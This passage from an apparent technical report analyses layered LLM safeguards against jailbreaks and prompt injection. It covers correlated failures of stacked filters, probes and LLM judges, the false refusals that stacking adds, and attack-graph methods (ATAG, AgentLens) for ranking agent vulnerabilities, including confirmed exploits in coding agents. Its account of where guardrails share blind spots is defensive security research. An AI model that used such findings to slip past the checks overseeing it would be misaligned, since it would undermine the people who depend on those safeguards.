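Comparison with the undefended model is even more important when measuring whether safeguards fail on the same prompts. The team ran 800 attack prompts through every safeguard and through the undefended model. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so both returned whatever the model produced. As a result, they had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the undefended model. Without that comparison, the correlation between them could be mistaken for a perfect shared blind spot. A low correlation can also mislead. In the separate attacks, the guard model's correlations with the other six safeguards were between 0.01 and 0.11, largely because it blocked nearly everything and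 so its results varied little.

A safeguard can block most attacks while adding little protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its outcomes still correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Treating this 64% block rate as an attenuation would credit the probe with the model's own refusals.

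*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which studies how much of a system's refusal comes from its guardrail, uses an undefended baseline for the same reason. On one model that accepts text and images, a text guard cut attack success from 45 to 0 when the request arrived as text, but only from 60 to 59 when it arrived in an image.

### The assembled stack

The team then attacked several combinations on Vicuna directly. The "predicted" column gives the share of requests that succeeded against every safeguard in the combination when each was tested alone.

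| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Token-anomaly check and perturbation vote | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| All six except the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| All seven | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

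No pair of safeguards did better than its stronger member. The stack of six did better than its strongest member, at 0.57 against 0.65, but the improvement was less than half what the separate tests had predicted.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to safeguards interacting once assembled, but luck in the search could account for much of it. Two separate runs against the undefended model each succeed on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula both succeed on 67% (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). The prediction method would therefore predict 67% success against a stack of two safeguards that do nothing, when the right answer is 74%. That error of 7 percentage points is about the size of the gaps for the four pairs, so the pairs are weak evidence that assembly made any safeguard worse. The method is still too optimistic, because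 it counts an unlucky search as protection.

Multiplying the raw success rates would be a much larger mistake. For the six safeguards, the product is 0.14, a quarter of the measured 0.57. Each raw rate includes the model's own resistance, so multiplying them counts that resistance six times. A better calculation multiplies the undefended rate of 0.74 by the share of successful attacks that each safeguard leaves (1 minus its attenuation). This gives 0.64 for the six safeguards, somewhat above the measured rate, and comes within 0.02 of the measured rate for every pair.

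Despite that agreement, the study doesn't show whether the effects of two working safeguards multiply, because none of the four pairs included two that each worked against the search. If one safeguard does nothing, the product is correct however the other one fails.

The full-stack results also don't establish whether the safeguards' effects multiply. Seven of 300 attacks succeeded against all seven safeguards, compared with nine against the guard model alone and five predicted from the separate tests. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. On Llama-2, none of the 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded. Without the guard model, 6% succeeded, compared with the 1% predicted from the separate tests, and the strongest of the six remaining safeguards did about as well alone as all six did together.

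The team chose the weaker model as their main target because nobody can measure whether safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail. The results are limited to two old 7-billion-parameter models and to single-message jailbreaks rather than prompt injection against an agent. An automated grader decided which attacks had succeeded. A researcher who relabeled several hundred answers, most of them difficult cases, found more successes than the grader had, but this did not change the conclusion about pairs.

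### False refusals as the cost of stacking

When any guardrail in a stack can block a request, a harmless request gets an answer only if every guardrail allows it. Two independent filters that each block 5% of harmless requests together block almost 10%. If both filters block the same harmless requests, the total stays at 5%.

Vicuna's safeguards did overlap. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested separately. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Luck in a search can't explain this gap, because these requests involved no search. The refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions and the perturbation vote changes the text it reads, and together they led to refusals that neither had caused separately. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398.

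Treating the safeguards as independent gives 81%, close to the measured 83%, but that calculation counts the model's own refusals seven times. Counting them once gives about 68%.

The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the harmless requests. The six additional safeguards added no detectable protection against the search and more than tripled the false refusals. On Llama-2, the full stack stopped every attack but also refused every harmless request in both sets. Even with no safeguard, though, half of the requests in the first set and 88% of those in the second had failed.

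These harmless requests resemble harmful ones, so the percentages would be lower for ordinary users. In *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a guardrail for models that handle text and images, versions of the guardrail wrongly blocked 6% to 15% of borderline requests but only 4% to 5% of ordinary text requests.

*CivicShield* (2026) proposes a seven-layer design for government chatbots and estimates, before the system is built, how often it would refuse harmless requests. The estimate uses an error rate for each layer, drawn partly from published studies. If every layer could block a request independently, together they would refuse 7.8% of harmless requests, which the paper calls unacceptable for a public service. The paper therefore proposes letting most layers raise a shared risk score instead of blocking a request outright, which lowers the estimate to below 3%. Both figures assume that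 the layers don't affect one another, and the Vicuna stack is a reason to test that assumption before relying on the figures.

### Newer models as judges

Tests with stronger models have given a clearer answer for guardrails that work. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks that examine an agent's action before it runs. One was a list of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges, including GPT-5.5 and several Claude models. The test actions included 560 that were dangerous enough that a check should have blocked them.

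| Combination | Missed by each alone | Product | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus and Claude Haiku judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second row almost exactly matches the case of two filters that each let through 10%. The judges together missed nearly five times as many dangerous actions as multiplication predicts, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. The rules and a judge together missed close to the number that multiplication predicts. These figures count an action as caught if a judge referred it to a person. Counting referrals as misses raises the 5.2% to 6.3% and leaves the 1.3% unchanged.

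Using a second judge from a different company helped little, because a DeepSeek judge missed many of the same actions as the OpenAI and Anthropic judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern outside security, where nine language models labeling the same texts were only about as useful as two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one.

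Near-independence did not make the rules strong. They missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set involving cloud systems and other infrastructure, which the rules did not cover. Yang then added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth. A panel of three judges had already caught every additional action these rules caught, so a stack with such a panel gained nothing. An analyst who multiplied individual scores would still have recorded a gain, because the rule layer's own score improved.

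Yang's statistical test also did not establish that the rules and judges were independent. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the rules and judges were about midway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody was trying to evade the checks, but an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and then only the judge's miss rate matters.

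### Combinations that do better than one guardrail

When two guardrails' failures are correlated, the second adds less protection, but it still helps if it catches some attacks that the first misses. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested many combinations of guardrails against a fixed set of attacks. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, a pair of guards on the input left 17.7% of the original attack success, and a pair on the output left 16.3%. All four together left 5.4%, which is about a third of what either pair left but more than the 2.9% expected if the two pairs' effects multiplied. These figures average several attacks and two models, so the comparison with 2.9% is approximate.

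Here too, stacking cost false refusals. The researchers repeated the test on two newer models and also sent each of them 250 harmless requests:

| Model | Guards | Fall in attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Two on the input | 90.4% | 1.2% |
| | Two on the input, two on the output | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two on the input | 84.8% | 1.2% |
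| | Two on the input, two on the output | 96.1% | 7.2% |

The larger stack looks worthwhile on the Gemini model. On GPT-5.4-mini, it lowered the attack success rate by only two more percentage points and caused over six times as many false refusals. The researchers chose attacks that had succeeded on undefended models and didn't adapt them to the guards, so an attacker who did adapt would probably succeed more often.

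Anthropic has better evidence that layering works on a strong model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined a probe that reads Claude's internal activity with a classifier that reads the conversation. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the combination let through substantially fewer attacks than either part alone. Pairing the classifier with a second one that also reads the conversation gave only a modest gain. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than the two classifiers' scores, which fits Yang's finding that checks of different kinds overlap less.

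Cunningham and colleagues' system averages the scores of the probe and the classifier and blocks a conversation only if the average is too high, so a mistake by one of them can't block a request by itself. They set every version to refuse the same 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so the improvement from combining the two did not come from refusing more. In the production version, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to the classifier. That version flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month-long trial. Human testers, who could adapt to it, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

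Guardrails can also differ in where they act. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes a configuration in which the model complied with every attack but the software around it carried out none of the actions. The policy checks that Aljumaily and colleagues tested worked similarly. In these cases, a second filter on the incoming page would have helped little if it missed the same text as the first, while a limit on what the agent may do doesn't depend on recognising the text as hostile.

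### Choosing and scoring a second guardrail

Layers can stop more attacks together than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing each layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Suppose filter A stops every crude attack but misses 20% of subtle ones, while filter B stops every subtle attack but misses 20% of crude ones. On an even mix, each misses 10%, but together they miss none. Choosing such a pair requires separate results for each type of attack. An overall average would hide the difference between A and B and depend on a mix of attacks that the attacker controls.

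By this reasoning, the guard model and the refusal-priming prompt are the most interesting pair in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The guard was strong against the automated search and weak against the rewriting model, while the prompt showed the opposite pattern. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not attack the two in combination, so whether each would stop the attacks the other misses is unknown. The prompt's 39% false refusal rate might rule it out anyway.

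If the invoice agent's two filters have been tested separately but not together, a cautious analyst would score the pair at the lower of the two rates at which attacks get through. Two filters that check the same page without altering it can't together let through more than the better one does alone, provided both rates were measured on the attacks the firm expects. If each filter lets through 10% of attacks, the residual risk is $3 per task, ten times the figure from multiplying the rates. AIVSS is similarly conservative, since it applies one mitigation factor regardless of the number of guardrails. To claim the 1% rate that multiplication gives, the firm would need to run about 300 independent attacks against both filters together and have all of them fail.

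## From node scores to a ranking: attack graphs of agent systems

To decide which nodes to repair first, an analyst needs to know how the nodes depend on each other as well as each node's residual success rate. An attacker who wants the invoice agent's money can't send text directly to the payment tool and has to take over another node first, so the payment tool's risk depends on how well the other nodes are protected. An analyst can represent these dependencies in an attack graph and use it to calculate the probability that an attacker reaches nodes outsiders can't access directly, and how a guardrail on one node changes the scores of others.

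### Bayesian attack graphs

The usual way to calculate with such graphs comes from network security. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray (2012), in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, drew graphs in which each node is a condition that helps an attacker, such as having full control of a server. An arrow between two nodes represents an exploit and carries its probability of success. Where the attacker needs several exploits, the probabilities multiply. Where any one of them is enough, the analyst combines them with a formula called noisy-OR:

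chance that the node falls = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Each p is the probability that one available exploit succeeds. Every open route adds to the risk here, whereas the maximum rule that Nagaraja and Bahsi used for the hospital counts only the easiest route.

In a small example, a remote attacker is active with probability 0.7 and can exploit a flaw in a server's file-transfer software or one in its remote-login service. These attacks succeed with probabilities 0.85 and 0.70. From the file-transfer flaw, the attacker gains full control of the server with probability 0.65, and from the login flaw with certainty. The chance of full control is therefore

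0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.85 × 0.65)(1 − 0.70 × 1)] = 0.61

A control is anything that lowers the conditional probability that a node is compromised. In the example, access control on the server lowers the chance of full control from 1.00 to 0.75 for an attacker who has exploited only the login flaw, and from 1.00 to 0.50 for one who has exploited both flaws. It does nothing against an attacker who has exploited only the file-transfer flaw. Across the graph, these changes lower the overall chance of full control from 0.61 to 0.38, and they also lower the chance that any node behind the server is compromised.

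Poolsappasit and colleagues assign these discounts by subjective belief. Under their numbers, an attacker with both footholds is less likely to succeed than one with only the login flaw, although an extra option should never lower the odds. Their exploit probabilities also have a weak basis, because they are just CVSS exploitability scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The graph doesn't depend on either choice, so an analyst who has measured rates can use those instead.

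The graph also shows why a team shouldn't pick controls by ranking their individual results. Poolsappasit and colleagues gave a test network 13 possible controls and invented values for gains and losses. Disabling port scans added 253 units of expected value alone and filtering external traffic added 587, but together they added only 729. A firewall and a workaround for a Microsoft flaw added 259 and 580 alone but 1,114 together. With a budget of 200 units, the four controls with the best individual results raised the expected value to 2,674. Replacing the fourth with two lower-ranked controls raised it to 2,809 and cost 11 units less.

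### ATAG

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts attack graphs to applications made up of several AI agents. It extends MulVAL, an open-source program that uses facts about a system and rules about attacks to work out which attacks are possible. The facts include which agent receives the user's input, which agents pass data to one another, and which language model each agent runs on.

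ATAG scores each agent as

agent risk = impact × attack success rate

Impact is the number of interactions the agent has with others. This is a crude substitute for harm, since an agent that makes payments but interacts with only one other agent would get a lower impact than a summariser that interacts with many. The success rate comes from the team's database of 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record describes an attack on a model version, so two agents that run on the same version get the same rate for the same attack, even if only one of them has a filter.

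To score a path, ATAG works forward from the attacks that an outsider can start:

1. For each attack step, it multiplies the risks of everything the step requires, including earlier steps and the recorded success rates of the weaknesses involved.
2. For each goal that a step achieves, it multiplies this product by the step's own risk score. If several steps lead to the same goal, it uses the one with the highest score.
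3. The score of the final goal becomes the score of the path, and the paths are sorted from riskiest to least risky.

Multiplying the risks along a path gives too low a score when several requirements share a cause. In one test application, an automated email responder, an orchestrator directs agents that fetch, sort and answer messages. Under the published rules, a data leak requires a successful injection at the orchestrator and two later failures that also depend on that injection. Following the procedure literally counts the orchestrator's risk four times. If that risk were 0.5, it would contribute a factor of 0.06 to the path score instead of 0.5, and the path would rank far too low. A Bayesian graph avoids this by counting the shared node once.

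ATAG records only whether a guardrail is missing. The other test application, a trip planner, has three agents that in turn choose a city, research it and write an itinerary. The modeled attack puts false information in the itinerary, and its first step requires that the city agent lack input sanitisation. Recording any sanitiser there, however weak, removes the whole attack path. The rules for the other two agents have no guardrail condition, so filtering the web pages that the research agent reads would change nothing in the model, even though the false information arrives through those pages. ATAG therefore counts the sanitiser as fully effective and the filter as useless, without testing either.

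In both applications, ATAG's graphs reproduced the attacks the team had carried out. This is evidence that the rules can represent realistic attacks on agents. But Gandhi and colleagues give no numerical ranking for either application, so the tests don't show whether the scores rank agents or paths sensibly.

### AgentLens

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records guardrails in more detail and then tests attack paths. AgentLens builds a graph from an agent's source code and configuration and marks components with potential weaknesses. It also looks for guardrails in prompts, settings, permission checks and approval steps. For each guardrail, it records the protected component, the type of mechanism and the exact rule. It then finds paths from where outside text enters to sensitive operations, such as running code, and removes duplicate paths.

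The order in which AgentLens tests the paths ignores the guardrails:

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

Severity is the total for all weaknesses on the path, and path length represents difficulty. Both are relative to the highest value among the agent's paths. The reasoning for using length is that a longer path gives an attack more chances to fail. A short path behind an excellent filter therefore stays ahead of a longer one with no protection. Lv and colleagues tested every path, so the order did not affect their results, and they provide no evidence that it is a good one.

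The guardrails matter when testing starts. A language model uses the details of each path, including its guardrails, to design a test in the form of a realistic task with several turns. AgentLens runs the task on the real agent with its defenses on and checks whether a security violation occurs. The researchers applied it to five open-source coding agents:

| Agent | Components with possible weaknesses | Paths | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
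|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities have received CVE numbers. Roo-Code had the fewest suspect components but more confirmed vulnerabilities than three of the other agents, so the number of suspect components would have been a poor basis for deciding which agent to work on first.

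A vulnerability in Aider shows why a yes-or-no record of guardrails is not enough. Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a web address, but it did not check whether the address pointed to an internal system, so the attack still worked once the user agreed. An analyst who recorded only that the path had an approval step could have dismissed the vulnerability.

Knowing the guardrails also made the tests stronger. When the researchers withheld that information, AgentLens confirmed fewer vulnerabilities in Aider because its character filters and file restrictions blocked some of the tests. A team that relied on those weaker tests would have overestimated Aider's defenses.

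A path with no confirmed vulnerability may still be exploitable. AgentLens found 15 of 20 known flaws in another agent, OpenClaw, with no false alarms. The underlying model alone found at most two. The results also vary slightly by chance, as five runs on Aider each confirmed seven or eight vulnerabilities. Each result is a yes or a no, so a team that wanted a residual success rate would have to repeat the attack on each path and count how often it worked.

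### A ranking that depends on one guardrail

A worked example shows what such a rate can do to a ranking. Suppose hostile text always arrives at an agent's web reader and its memory store, so reach is 1 for both. Attacks succeed 40% of the time on the reader, which has an impact of 6, and 15% of the time on the memory, which has an impact of 8. An attacker who controls either one can then try to misuse the payment tool, which has an impact of 10, and succeeds 30% of the time. If the two routes are independent, the payment tool's score is

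10 × [1 − (1 − 0.40 × 0.30)(1 − 0.15 × 0.30)] = 1.6

The team then adds a guardrail to the reader. It believes that the guardrail cuts attack success to 2%, but the true figure is 30%:

| Node | No guardrail (40%) | Believed effect (2%) | True effect (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | 2.4 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Memory store | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Payment tool | 1.6 | 0.51 | 1.3 |
| Ranked first | Reader | Memory | Reader |

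The team would repair the memory first, even though the reader is still the most serious problem. The team believes the attenuation is 0.95, but it is actually 0.25. Several published defenses show a gap at least as large between static and adaptive tests.

The reader and the memory tie when attacks on the reader succeed 20% of the time, an attenuation of 0.5. To rank them, the team therefore needs only good evidence of whether the rate is above or below 20%. A fixed discount determines the ranking without any evidence. Multiplying the reader's score by 0.67, the AIVSS factor for strong mitigation, gives 1.6 and keeps the reader first. MAESTRO's factor for a partial mitigation gives 1.2, a tie with the memory, and its factor for a complete mitigation gives zero.

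### Guardrails at shared entry points

The reader's guardrail also protects the payment tool behind the reader. If the guardrail worked as believed, it would lower the reader's score by 2.28 and the payment tool's by 1.09, so almost a third of the total reduction would come from a node the team hadn't changed. Poolsappasit and colleagues noticed that some controls recurred in their best plans, and suggest that these may protect junctions from which an attacker can reach several targets. But if a guardrail at a junction fails, the risk rises at all of those targets.

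A node's score records the harm that occurs at that node, whereas a repair list should reflect how much risk a repair removes from the whole graph. For the example, a perfect repair of each node would remove:

| Repaired node | No guardrail (40%) | Believed effect (2%) | True effect (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | 3.5 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| Memory store | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Payment tool | 1.6 | 0.51 | 1.3 |

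The first repair is the same as before in every column, but the second changes. With the true figure, the payment tool scores higher than the memory (1.3 against 1.2), yet repairing the memory removes more risk because it also closes a route to the payment tool. These reductions in risk overlap, so a team can't add them up. It has to either recalculate the graph after each repair or compare whole sets of repairs from the start.

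### Ranks with ranges

If the team knows only that attacks on the reader succeed somewhere between 2% and 30% of the time, it should report what that range does to the order:

| Node | Score with no guardrail | Residual score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | 2.4 | 0.12–1.8 | 1st to 3rd |
| Memory store | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1st to 3rd |
| Payment tool | 1.6 | 0.51–1.3 | 2nd or 3rd |

If every rate in the range is equally likely, the memory has a 64% probability of ranking first and the reader has a 36% probability. When several inputs are uncertain, simulation can estimate these probabilities. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) draw a value for each uncertain input from a distribution, recalculate the whole network and repeat. For a ranking, the analyst would count how often each node came first. Each run should use a single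 value for the reader's success rate, because that rate affects both the reader and the payment tool.

A sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain rates most affect the result. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel, 2021) calculates the attacker's chance of reaching the final goal twice, once with an input set to certain success and once with it set to certain failure. The difference is the goal's sensitivity to that input. In the paper's example of a small company network, the sensitivity was 0.78 for a flaw in the database server but only 0.01 for a permitted connection between the workstations and the web server, so even a large error in the second input would have little effect on the result.

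In the agent example, the payment tool's sensitivity to the reader is 0.29, so misjudging the reader's success rate by 28 percentage points changes the payment tool's chance of being compromised by about 8 percentage points. That is the difference between its scores of 0.51 and 1.3.

Murray and colleagues recommend spending assessment effort where it would most change the uncertainty about the overall risk, which here means testing the reader's guardrail again. If 6 of 20 independent adaptive attacks succeeded, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 15% to 52%, which includes the 20% at which the order changes. With 30 successes in 100 attacks, the interval would run from 22% to 40%, which is enough to rank the reader above the memory if the other inputs are right.

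The table should include the unguarded scores because a residual score doesn't show how much it depends on the guardrail. The reader's believed score is 0.12, which another node might score with no guardrail, but the reader's would return to 2.4 if an update disabled its guardrail or attackers learned to defeat it, and the payment tool's would return to 1.6. If the guardrail worked as believed but was off 5% of the time, the reader's average success rate would be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, almost double the believed figure. A team can use the gap between a node's unguarded and residual scores to decide which guardrails to monitor and retest most often.

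### Correlated routes

The payment tool's score is based on the assumption that the two routes to it succeed or fail independently. In Poolsappasit and colleagues' server example, both routes need the same remote attacker to be active, so treating them as independent would give a 69% chance of full control instead of 61%. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating a shared node directly instead of combining the totals for whole paths. When a factor such as the attacker's skill affects several steps, they recommend adding it to the graph as a common cause.

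Positive correlation between alternative routes lowers the attacker's overall chance, because the second route is less likely to work when the first has failed. But correlation between safeguards helps the attacker. In the agent example, the reader route reaches the payment tool 12% of the time and the memory route 4.5%. If the memory route worked only when the reader route did, the payment tool's score would be 1.2 instead of 1.6.

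A dependence between the reader and the memory themselves can change the ranking much more. Suppose the memory stores only notes on web pages, so an attacker can corrupt it only by first taking over the reader. To match the original 15%, the memory must then fall in 37.5% of the cases in which the reader does. The scores become:

| Attack success on the reader | Web reader | Memory store | Payment tool |
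|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The reader now ranks first no matter how well its guardrail works, because a better guardrail lowers every score by the same proportion. The ranking reversed in the original example only because the attacker had a separate way into the memory. A team that wrongly assumed a separate way in would repair the memory first, even when the reader's guardrail already protected the memory.

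Records of the agent's actions can help decide which arrows to draw. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from live runs of OpenClaw and traces a suspicious action back to where the hostile text entered. The graph is meant for investigating incidents, not scoring, but it could show whether corrupted notes came from the web reader or elsewhere.

Memory also creates loops, since the model writes notes that it later reads. Poolsappasit and colleagues leave loops out of their graphs because an attacker gains nothing by returning to a state already reached. That reasoning is less reliable for an agent, because planted text that the model ignored once may influence it on a later reading, so each reading counts as another attempt.

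Noisy-OR also assumes that a compromised node can only make the next one more likely to fall. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary mistakes, not attacks, and allows for an agent that notices and corrects an error it receives. Its model estimates separate effects for messages from correct and incorrect senders. It predicted errors in the final answer better than an established baseline by about 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hostile text can also weaken as it moves through an agent, as happened in the indirect attacks on NVIDIA's research assistant. The 30% success rate at the payment tool should therefore be measured with text that has already passed through the reader or the memory.
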